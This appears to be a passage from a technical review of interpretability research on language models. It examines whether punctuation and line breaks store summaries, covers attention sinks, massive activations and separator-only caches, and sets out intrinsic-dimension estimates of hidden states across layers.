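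Important attention heads attended mainly to the comma after the phrase about the person in question. The researchers replaced the value vectors at different tokens with those from a story where the preferences were reversed. They also fixed the attention weights so that the model could not attend less to the altered tokens.

| Values replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Phrases about the two people, with their commas | −75% |
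| Phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The two commas only | −37% |

So the two commas contributed about as much as the phrases before them. A model could hardly tell from a comma alone whether John likes parties, so these heads must be using information that earlier layers stored in the commas' hidden states.

In a version with full stops, Tigges and colleagues added irrelevant sentences after each preference. Without the extra text, replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 extra tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. They conclude that summaries become more important with distance. The ratio could also rise because the phrases lose influence while the full stops keep theirs, though the model would still rely relatively more on the full stops.

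They repeated the test on real one-sentence film reviews, using only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy before any intervention was 100%.

| Intervention | Change in the score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | −71% | 62% |
| Remove it at commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Replace each comma's state with the average comma's | −17% | 81% |
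| Remove random directions at every token | less than 1% | almost unchanged |

The average comma is a gentler replacement than zeros because it still resembles a comma. Tigges and colleagues say that nearly half of the effect of the sentiment direction passes through commas. This is true when the effect is measured by accuracy (18 points out of 38), but the share is only about a quarter when it is measured by the gap between the scores (18 out of 71). The two measures can differ because small changes flip the label of reviews whose scores were nearly tied. The experiment shows that the model uses sentiment stored at commas, but it doesn't test other neutral words, so it doesn't show that commas store more sentiment than words such as "film" or "the".

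In another task, the model stored the summary at a noun. GPT-2 Small had to complete reviews that ended with "Conclusion: This movie is". Attention heads collected the review's sentiment at this last "movie", and later heads used it from there to choose the next word. In the party stories, some heads also wrote information to the repeated name near the end of the prompt. Models can therefore place summaries at content words when these come at a convenient point.

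### Line breaks and the coming rhyme

A line break in a poem may hold information about words the model has not yet written. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the feed-forward blocks that splits their computation into features, and found features for "rabbit" active at the line break before the second line.

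*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with words such as "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the ending also changed. When they injected "green", which neither rhymes nor fits the topic, the model ended the line with it. The same kind of change at other tokens had no effect. However, the evidence is a few examples from one closed model, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

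Maar and colleagues therefore developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, for example from words like "sing" to words like "light", they computed

$$s = 1.5\,\bigl(\bar h_{\text{light}} - \bar h_{\text{sing}}\bigr)$$

Here each $\bar h$ is the average hidden state at one position over 85 first lines with that rhyme. They added $s$ to the hidden state at a single token of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the wording changed well before the rhyming word.

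Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where the effect was slightly weaker than at the last word. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attended to both the last word and the line break, so the model could get the rhyme from either.

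In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and swapped the hidden states at one position between the two lines, in all layers at once. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the swapped-in word.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the line break |
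|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Linear probes could nevertheless predict the coming rhyme word from the line break in the largest model of each family, and did so better than from the tokens after it. But Qwen and Llama make almost no use of this information at the line break.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui also swapped hidden states one layer at a time. Swaps at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. Swaps at the line break began to work at about the same depth and peaked at a 63% success rate in layer 33. The first full stop in DeepSeek-Coder shows a similar pattern, but much earlier in the network. The rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, so the architecture doesn't guarantee this result the way it does when the model predicts the answer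 directly from a question mark. The 63% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only five pairs of lines, whose success rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried, 57% of the second lines took the new rhyme. That is 90% of the effect of replacing the line break's whole state at the best layer. Replacing feed-forward outputs at the line break had no effect.

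Neither study explains why only some models use the line break. Size alone can't be the reason, since Gemma 2 9B uses it and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization doesn't fully explain the difference either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate and show no effect.

The swap results also leave unclear how much planning takes place at the line break. A copy of the sound of "fright" would be enough to produce them, even if the model had not yet chosen a rhyme word. Lindsey and colleagues' "rabbit" features are stronger evidence that a model has already chosen a word. To test whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the second line again. It chose a word with the original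 rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line had already made that rhyme more likely. This held for all 23 models, including those that made little use of the line break, so a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing it there.

### Decoding the next paragraph

Preparing a later word is unusually useful when a text rhymes. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, linear probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

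The general content of upcoming text may be easier to recover than its exact words. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines a residual stream decoder as any method that reconstructs future content from a model's current activations better than chance. A ParaScope is such a decoder for the next paragraph or section. For example, one could apply it at a paragraph break and compare its output with what the model writes next.

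A decoder could succeed even if the model has not planned the paragraph. After a list of ingredients, for example, it could predict that cooking instructions will follow by detecting only the topic. An interchange could test whether the model relies on the paragraph break. Researchers would replace the break's hidden states with those from another document, leave the earlier text in place, and check which document's topic the next paragraph follows. They would also need to swap the hidden states of an ordinary word just before the break, to see whether the break has more influence.

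## How attention reads punctuation, and when attention is not storage

Some researchers infer that punctuation marks store summaries because these marks receive so much attention. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2024) plotted the attention weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a short mathematics problem and found that commas and full stops received more attention than nouns and verbs. They suggest that the model compresses each stretch of text into the separator that ends it.

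The weights of an attention head must sum to one, so even when nothing in the earlier text is useful to the head, it still has to put its weight on some token. A full stop may receive weight because it holds a summary, or because attending to it has almost no effect.

### What an attention weight moves

A head adds the weighted sum of the value vectors to the residual stream, so the effect of a weight depends on the value vector it multiplies. Suppose two heads each put a weight of 0.6 on the full stop after "Dave is nice". If the full stop's value vector is (3, 4) in the first head and (0.03, 0.04) in the second, it contributes (1.8, 2.4) to the first head's output but only (0.018, 0.024) to the second's, a hundred times less. A plot of the attention weights would show the same weight on the full stop for both heads. In the second head, the full stop's main effect is to leave only 0.4 of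 the weight for all the other tokens.

Even a long value vector doesn't prove that the full stop holds a summary. If the vector is the same after every sentence, the head just adds a constant. *RefAM* (2025) gives an example from outside language modelling, a system that finds the object in an image that matches a phrase. The tokens that attracted the most attention were mostly stopwords. Their value vectors were only about a quarter shorter than those of content words (95.5 against 126.3), but removing these tokens did no harm.

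Punctuation may also attract attention because it is frequent. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that punctuation marks in the translation model NLLB-200 receive attention in proportion to how often they occur in the training text. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that separators attract attention partly because they often appear near all other tokens. If so, a full stop would receive a lot of attention whether or not it held a summary.

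### Attention sinks and massive activations

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, which every later token can attend to, and is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Qiu and colleagues found that in a model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer (cited in Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). Punctuation marks and other delimiters can also be sinks.

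Sinks often coincide with massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes a common definition, by which a hidden-state coordinate is massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the layer's median. Such values occur mostly at the first token or at delimiters. The thresholds don't suit small models, which show the same pattern at lower values.

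Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the large values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer's feed-forward block writes them, and the feed-forward block in the 31st layer, the second to last, cancels them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations start at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. Until then, the first token's hidden state is about as large as those of the other tokens.

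In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward block that writes the large values acts approximately as

$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $m_k$ is the output at coordinate $k$, $\tilde h$ is the normalised hidden state and $s$ is a fixed direction of length 1. The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large for only a few coordinates. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $\tilde h$ has a length of 64. If its cosine similarity with $s$ is 0.5, the squared term is 1,024. If the similarity is 0.02, it is only about 1.6. A few tokens therefore get enormous values while the rest get ordinary ones. The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together.

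The next attention block normalises the hidden state by dividing it by its overall size. If one coordinate is 1,000 and the other 4,095 are about 1, normalisation changes the large one to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. The vector and the key computed from it are then almost the same whatever the text. Heads can learn queries that match this key, which makes the token a sink. Shi and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state keeps nearly the same direction across different inputs once the massive activation has formed, and that sinks appear in the next layer.

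A full stop with a massive activation therefore probably passes on very little information about its sentence. A decoder trained on its hidden state might still recover the sentence from the small coordinates, but normalisation shrinks those coordinates greatly before other tokens can use them. Only a few tokens in a prompt have massive activations, though, so most punctuation marks in a long text could still store summaries.

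### Why models develop sinks

The simplest account is that softmax requires the weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy needs to attend to a token that contributes little. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues gave heads another way to contribute little, by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate that can be close to zero. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not reproduce this effect in models with about a million parameters, which may be too small to show it.

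OpenAI's GPT-OSS models are harder to explain with this account because their attention heads can put weight on a learned extra option instead of a token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) still found sinks at the first token in the middle layers of these models. The paper suggests that they still use the first token as a learned constant because the extra option has no value vector.

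According to McClendon and colleagues, Barbero and colleagues offer another explanation, that sinks prevent overmixing. If every layer averages over many tokens, the hidden states can become too similar to distinguish. A head that attends to a sink barely changes the other tokens' hidden states. This account and the softmax account could both be right, since this one explains why sinks may benefit a deep model and the softmax account explains why a head needs a sink at all.

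Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations cause sinks. The order in which the two appear across layers fits the view that they do. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. During training, however, sinks could cause massive activations. A token that many later tokens attend to receives gradients from all of them. Normalisation divides the gradient by the size of the hidden state, so a very large state keeps the token's gradient from becoming excessive. McClendon and colleagues build on this explanation, but find that the size of the whole hidden state matters more than that of any single coordinate.

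Several changes to the architecture separate the two phenomena.

| Change | Massive activations | Attention sinks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different normalisation | suppressed | remain | Sun, Canziani and colleagues |
| Weaker gradients through the values | suppressed | remain | McClendon and colleagues |
| One gate shared by all heads | reduced | 30.1% of attention | Rizwan and colleagues |
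| Softmax that lets weights add up to less than one | remain | removed | Vemula |

Vemula (2026) reports the last result in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, citing earlier work. Massive activations and attention sinks can each occur without the other, even if massive activations help produce sinks in standard models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text, and they describe the overlap as largely a side effect of the usual design.

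Vemula argues instead that models need massive activations. He split the residual stream into a scratch stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream from which the model makes its predictions. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, the protected stream still developed large values at the first token, which should not have happened if massive activations arose only because one stream had to serve both purposes.

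However, the protected stream is a running sum of transformed copies of the scratch stream, and the transformation starts out as a simple copy. The large values occurred in the same dimension in both streams, so the protected stream may have inherited them from the scratch stream. Vemula also trained an ordinary model that normalises queries and keys. It had much smaller outliers, did not concentrate them at the first token, and predicted text about equally well. The experiment shows that splitting the stream doesn't remove massive activations, but it doesn't show that a model needs them.

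### Why a layer looks compressed

Massive activations also distort measurements of a whole layer. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied compression valleys, groups of middle layers in which the hidden states seem to occupy very few directions. They put the hidden states of a prompt into the rows of a matrix $X$ and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \ldots$, which measure how far the rows extend along perpendicular directions. They then calculated an entropy:

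$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is low if one or a few directions account for nearly all the squared length of the rows.

A single very long row is enough to make it low. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The square of the largest singular value is the greatest total squared length that the rows can have along any one direction. Along the first token's own direction, that token contributes $M$ and the others contribute $\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well they align with it. Therefore

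$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens whose hidden states are at right angles to one another. If all have length 1, the entropy is about 6.9, using natural logarithms. If the first instead has length 1,000, $p_1$ is about 0.999 and the entropy falls to about 0.015, even though the other 999 hidden states haven't changed. A compression valley by this measure therefore doesn't show that the model has compressed what it stores at the other tokens. Measuring the entropy without the first token would be a better test.

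Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems. When the first token's hidden state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy dropped and sinks appeared. Across layers, changes in the length of this hidden state correlated at −0.9 with changes in entropy and at 0.58 with changes in the share of heads that had a sink. They saw the same pattern in models with up to 120 billion parameters, but tested those on only one prompt. The pattern arose differently in Gemma 7B, where the first token's hidden state was already long after the embedding and those of the other tokens became shorter.

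They then removed the first layer's feed-forward output at only the first token of Llama-3-8B. The entropy in the middle layers stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell from 85–100% to zero. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and removing only one stage had a partial effect. In some models, sinks remained even after the compression disappeared.

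This experiment shows that something in the feed-forward output causes the sinks in Llama-3-8B. It doesn't show that the hidden state's size is the cause, because the removal also changes the state's direction, and normalisation eliminates most differences in size before attention. The large coordinates may matter mainly because they give the token a fixed direction that attention heads can detect.

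Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the valley as one of three phases. In their account, early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and limit further mixing, and late layers refine the next prediction. Linear probes for classification did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, so the middle layers still hold information about the text. That could mean that the model has removed irrelevant detail, or that most hidden states were never compressed.

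### Keeping only the separators

If separators summarise the text before them, a model should be able to continue without most of the original words. Chen and colleagues tested this with SepLLM, which keeps the keys and values of only the first few tokens (the sinks), the most recent tokens, and every separator in between. It recognises nine separators, including commas, full stops and line breaks.

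They applied this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct without further training. The comparison method, StreamingLLM, keeps only the first and most recent tokens. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Both tests put solved examples before each question.

| Keys and values kept | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K cache | MMLU accuracy | MMLU cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.8% | 100% | 65.7% | 100% |
| First 3, last 256 and all separators | 77.2% | 47.4% | 64.7% | 44.6% |
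| First 3 and last 256 | 69.7% | 26.0% | 62.1% | 37.7% |
| First 3 and last 380 | 70.9% | 47.5% | 63.4% | 52.5% |

On GSM8K, keeping the separators scored 6.3 points higher than using the same amount of memory for additional recent tokens. Because both methods keep the first three tokens, the usual attention sink can't explain the difference. On MMLU, the advantage was only 1.3 points, with a smaller cache.

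The small loss in accuracy compared with the full cache is less informative than it seems. The last 256 tokens usually include the whole question and much of the answer so far, so the model can read these directly. It loses most of the solved examples, but these mainly show how to lay out an answer. Line breaks and full stops could preserve that layout without storing the facts in each example.

Choosing tokens by how much attention they receive works almost as well as keeping separators. With a cache of about the same size, three such methods scored 75.8–76.5% on GSM8K, against 77.2% for SepLLM. The gap was wider when the answer also had to follow the expected format (72.0–75.1% against 77.2%). When Chen and colleagues kept one token at fixed intervals instead of the separators, the results were clearly worse. A stricter control would keep the last content word of each segment, which, like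 a separator, can draw on everything before it.

A retrieval test provides more direct evidence of storage. Chen and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked the model for it later. With SepLLM, the model usually found the fact, even though the cache no longer held the words that stated it. With StreamingLLM, it failed. Some token retained by SepLLM must have carried the content. It wasn't necessarily the full stop right after the fact, because later separators could have copied the fact while its words were still among the recent tokens.

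SepLLM can also apply the same restriction during training. Chen and colleagues trained versions of Pythia-160M on about 300 billion tokens and tested them on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage.

| Attention during training | LAMBADA accuracy | Cache used |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 33.3% | 100% |
| First and last 64 | 26.7% | 15.3% |
| Separators, first and last 64 | 29.0% | 25.4% |
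| Separators, first and last 128 | 33.2% | 32.3% |

With a window of 128 recent tokens, the restricted model matched the ordinary one while using a third of the cache. Training under this restriction strongly favors storing earlier text at separators, because the model can't reach most distant words any other way. The result therefore shows that separators can store earlier text, but it doesn't show whether they do so in ordinary models.

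Existing models also adapt quickly to SepLLM. The base version of Llama-3-8B scored 54.4% on GSM8K with its full cache and 56.0% after 500 steps of fine-tuning with SepLLM. The instruction-tuned version went from 77.3% to 77.6% after 200 steps. Both fine-tuned models used 47% of the full cache. The fine-tuning may have improved the models in other ways, so the small gains don't show that discarding tokens helps.

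### Adding separators to long lists of numbers

Inserted separators can redirect attention even when they don't summarise anything. In *SepSeq*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models long lists of numbers and replaced the delimiter after every 16th number with a line break, keeping the number of tokens the same. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose from 51.6% to 69.9%.

| Task | Ordinary list | With line breaks |
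|---|---|---|
| Count the ones in a list of zeros and ones | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Find the position of the last one | 38.8% | 86.6% |
| Find the position of the largest whole number | 75.3% | 92.4% |
| Answer questions about stock prices | 13.2% | 27.4% |
| Reason about a list of numbers | 36.3% | 36.7% |

Later tokens paid more attention to the line breaks than to ordinary delimiters, and less attention to numbers in other segments. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that the line breaks act as attention sinks and help the model attend to one segment at a time. They argue that a line break's high attention score increases the softmax denominator, which reduces the weight on numbers in earlier segments.

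But the weights on numbers in the current segment fall by the same factor. If the denominator doubles, weights of 0.04 and 0.02 become 0.02 and 0.01, so the first number still gets twice as much as the second. A sink alone therefore can't make a head favour nearby numbers over distant ones. The line breaks must also change the numbers' scores.

The separators may also help the model keep count. With 16 numbers per line, a number's position follows from its line and its place in that line. This would explain why finding the last one improved so much. The choice of symbol made little difference on the simpler tasks, where a backslash worked at least as well as a line break. Qwen3-0.6B did worse with separators, and clear gains began at 4 billion parameters.

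Su and colleagues found that a separator can also increase attention to distant tokens. In a task where the model had to look up a word in a list of examples, separating the examples with line breaks instead of spaces raised attention to the correct entry by 25% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Here too, the separator changed how the model used other tokens, but neither study shows that it stored their content. Liu and colleagues report that their sentence markers received more attention than ordinary punctuation on GSM8K, but this alone doesn't show whether the markers stored content.

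### Telling a summary from a sink

For any one full stop, the two explanations make different predictions.

| Observation | If the full stop holds a summary | If it is a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Its value vector after different sentences | varies with their content | is close to zero or nearly constant |
| Replacing its value with that of an average full stop | worsens answers about its sentence | has little effect |
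| Replacing its value with that from another sentence | moves answers towards the other sentence | has little effect |
| Discarding its key and value but keeping the first token | mainly affects questions about its sentence | has little effect, or affects all questions alike |

In the replacement tests, researchers have to keep the attention weights fixed. Otherwise the answer could change because attention moved to other tokens. The last test can miss a summary if the original words are still in the cache, so researchers should also repeat it with those words removed.

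Tigges and colleagues kept the weights fixed in their comma swaps in the party stories, and the answers still shifted, so those commas held content that the model used. Chauhan and colleagues' zeroing results are harder to interpret, because removing a sink could also disrupt the model. Sinks might also explain why Dangal and Shakya's models did not reliably improve when they directed more attention to function tokens.

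Each head computes its own key and value from the same hidden state, so one head can use a full stop as an attention sink while another copies a fact from it. Averaging over all heads would hide this difference, so researchers need to test each head separately.

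## The dimension of the token cloud from layer to layer

A token cloud may lie close to a shape with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, just as a sheet of paper is two-dimensional even when rolled up in a three-dimensional room. Researchers estimate the dimension of that shape, called the cloud's intrinsic dimension, at each layer to see how the cloud changes as hidden states come to include more context.

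### Estimating dimension from neighbours

If points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional shape, the number of points within a distance $r$ of any one of them is proportional to $r^d$. Doubling the distance doubles this number on a line, quadruples it on a sheet and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. We can therefore find $d$ by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with $r$.

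The TwoNN estimator needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$, so it lies within a smaller distance $r$ with probability $(r/r_2)^d$. For the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this gives

$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The logarithm of $\mu$ then has an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which Mabrok (2026) uses in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, is one divided by the average logarithm:

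$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln (r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}$$

Suppose four tokens have ratios of 1.05, 1.07, 1.10 and 1.20. Their logarithms are 0.049, 0.068, 0.095 and 0.182, which add up to 0.394, so the estimated dimension is $4/0.394$, or about 10. Ratios closer to one give a higher dimension. The median ratio should be about 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.017 in forty, so small changes in distance can change the estimate a great deal.

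GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, applies the same idea to wider neighbourhoods. It usually compares the distance to the $k$-th neighbour with the distance to the neighbour halfway there, number $k/2$. For evenly spread points, the probability density of this ratio is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{k/2-1}}{B(k/2,\,k/2)\;\mu^{(k-1)d+1}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a normalising constant here. GRIDE picks the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k = 2$, the formula reduces to TwoNN. A larger $k$ makes the estimate less sensitive to noise in the smallest distances, but the points must then be evenly spread over a larger region.

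### One prompt or many

Researchers measure two main kinds of cloud. One contains all the tokens of a single prompt. The other contains one token from each of many prompts, usually the last token, because only its hidden state can depend on the whole prompt.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) measured clouds of the first kind in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They published the study in January 2025 under a different title and have since revised it. They took 2,244 texts from a sample of the Pile, a large training corpus, and cut each to its first 1,024 tokens. The researchers recommend prompts of at least about 500 tokens because shorter ones have too few points for a reliable estimate.

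The four models were Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The dimension estimated with GRIDE at $k = 4$ was on the order of 10, rising to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falling. Two other neighbour-based estimators gave similar profiles. Prompts with higher average surprisal tended to have a higher dimension.

Viswanathan and colleagues also checked whether the points were evenly spread. In six prompts in Llama, the density around a typical token was roughly constant out to about 20 neighbours, well beyond the four that the estimate used. In one prompt, the ratios for the first two neighbours followed the TwoNN law. The ratios for the second and fourth neighbours did not, which is expected because GRIDE predicts a different distribution for them.

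Mabrok studied a third kind of cloud by pooling about 1,800 tokens from several passages of Wikipedia articles and running them through six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The TwoNN estimate of the cloud's dimension peaked in the middle layers at 19.2 to 22.1, although each hidden state had 768 to 2,048 components, depending on the model. An estimator that uses more neighbours gave peaks of 23.1 to 29.8.

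The peaks may be less alike than they look, because neighbour-based estimators increasingly underestimate dimension as it rises. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) tested TwoNN on artificial clouds of known dimension. TwoNN estimated 14 for a true dimension of 15, 28 for 40, and 45 for 80, so a doubling from 40 to 80 looked like a rise of about 60%. Mabrok's models are also all small and old by 2026 standards.

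### Shuffled text

To see how the dimension depends on the text's coherence, Viswanathan and colleagues cut prompts into blocks and shuffled the blocks. They started with four blocks of 256 tokens and made the blocks four times smaller at each step, until they were shuffling single tokens. In an example prompt in Llama, the peak dimension rose as the blocks shrank. Averaged over all 2,244 prompts, fully shuffled text had a higher dimension than the original. Six prompts in Mistral and Pythia showed the same pattern.

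They also replaced some of the words in a set of Wikipedia texts with random ones, without changing the order of the rest. Replacing 10% of the words already raised the average dimension in Llama, and most of the increase had occurred by 40–60%.

Viswanathan and colleagues report that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that shuffling had the opposite effect, lowering the dimension of clouds made of the last tokens from many prompts. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues also found that the dimension peaks in the intermediate layers, which they interpret as a phase in which the model combines abstract information about the text.

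One result compares tokens within a single prompt, and the other compares the last tokens of different prompts. Tokens in one prompt share a topic and belong to related phrases, so their hidden states have much in common. Shuffling breaks up the phrases, so the hidden states can vary more independently. Last tokens come from separate texts, perhaps one about surgery and another about tax law. The model can extract a different topic, style and situation from each coherent text, but it can extract less from shuffled texts, so their last tokens may differ in fewer ways.

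Viswanathan and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why the estimates are around 40 for last tokens and around 10 for single prompts. Unrelated prompts share little meaning, which raises the dimension of the last-token cloud. This doesn't by itself explain why shuffling has opposite effects. The explanation above, that shuffled prompts leave the model with less to extract, would account for them, but it is an inference from the two results.

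### The number of different words

Shuffling a prompt usually changes its last token, and the dimension estimate depends on which last tokens a cloud contains. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, studied this with clouds of 10,000 last tokens. Each prompt had three full sentences from Wikipedia and part of a fourth, ending in a chosen noun. They varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000.

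Hidden states of the same word usually lie closer to one another than to those of other words. With few nouns and a small $k$, a token's nearest neighbours are therefore all occurrences of the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate measures how that noun's hidden state varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime. With many nouns, the neighbours have to be other nouns, and the estimate measures how the nouns are arranged relative to one another. They call this the global regime.

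The switch begins when the number of samples per noun, $m$, falls to $k$. With $N$ samples in total, the number of different nouns at this point is

$$n = \frac{N}{k}$$

For 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, it is about 78. GRIDE then compares the 64th and 128th neighbours.

| Different nouns | Samples per noun | Where the neighbours can come from |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | both from the same noun (local) |
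| 100 | 100 | the 64th from the same noun, the 128th only from another (mixed) |
| 1,000 | 10 | both only from other nouns (global) |

In eight models with up to 12 billion parameters, the switch occurred where the formula predicts. Adding nouns lowered the estimate in the local regime and raised it to a plateau in the global regime. Osman and colleagues found the middle-layer peak in both regimes. A second, sharper peak in the late layers appeared only near the switch, so they consider it an artefact.

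A comparison between parts of speech can reverse depending on whether the estimates are global or local. In a sample of ordinary text, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions. With 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, each noun occurred fewer than four times on average and each preposition about 233 times, so the estimate was mainly global for nouns and largely local for prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind and 400 samples of each word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

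The matched comparison is relevant to function tokens because it is entirely in the local regime. A preposition's hidden state seems to vary with context in more directions than a noun's. This fits Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that a decoder rebuilds the preceding text better from prepositions than from nouns. However, the extra directions could also reflect predictions of the next word, or grammatical differences that carry little information about the earlier text.

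The same issue affects clouds from a single prompt. If "the" occurs 50 times among 1,024 tokens, each occurrence's four nearest neighbours may all be other occurrences of "the", while a word that occurs once can only have other words as neighbours. The prompt's dimension estimate combines both cases. Shuffling raises the dimension but keeps the word counts the same, so a change in vocabulary can't explain the increase. Replacing words with random ones changes the vocabulary, which makes that experiment harder to interpret.

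### Grammatical categories from layer to layer

*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* estimates the dimension around each part of speech within a document, using 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The method counts neighbours in two balls around each token, where the smaller ball's radius is $\tau$ times the larger one's. If the average counts for one part of speech are $\bar k_A$ in the smaller ball and $\bar k_B$ in the larger, the estimate is

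$$\hat d = \frac{\ln(\bar k_A/\bar k_B)}{\ln \tau}$$

For example, if reducing the radius by 10% reduces the average number of neighbours from 100 to 35, the dimension is about 10. The neighbours can belong to any part of speech.

The researchers conclude that function words expand into more dimensions and contract again earlier than content words do. In Gemma 2 2B, the dimension of function words peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, as did that of verbs and adverbs, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. Llama-3.2-3B fits this conclusion less well. Prepositions peaked first, at layer 4, followed by determiners and pronouns at layer 9. But all parts of speech peaked at layer 15, and determiners and pronouns peaked again at layer 19. In all four models, including two encoders, the dimensions of the parts of speech became more similar in the last layers.

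A cloud can keep the same dimension while its tokens change places, so the study also tracks which tokens are neighbours. For each token, it finds the nearest neighbour at one layer and checks how that neighbour ranks by distance at another. In the two decoder models, the neighbours of function words in the middle layers were the least informative about their neighbours in the first layer.

The researchers attribute this to function words joining with the words they introduce, such as "the" with "surgeon". But in a decoder, the causal mask prevents "the" from attending to "surgeon" at any layer, so the change must come from earlier text, perhaps as the model starts to predict the noun.

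A simple classifier could distinguish function words from content words using only each token's dimension and neighbour rankings across layers. It reached 80% accuracy with the measurements from Llama-3.2-3B and 88% with those from all four models combined, compared with 59% when the researchers scrambled each token's combined measurements. The geometry differs between the two groups, but repetition may partly explain this. Most determiners in a document are the same few words, so they have many near-copies nearby, while nouns are more varied. Osman and colleagues' results show that such repetition alone can change a dimension estimate.

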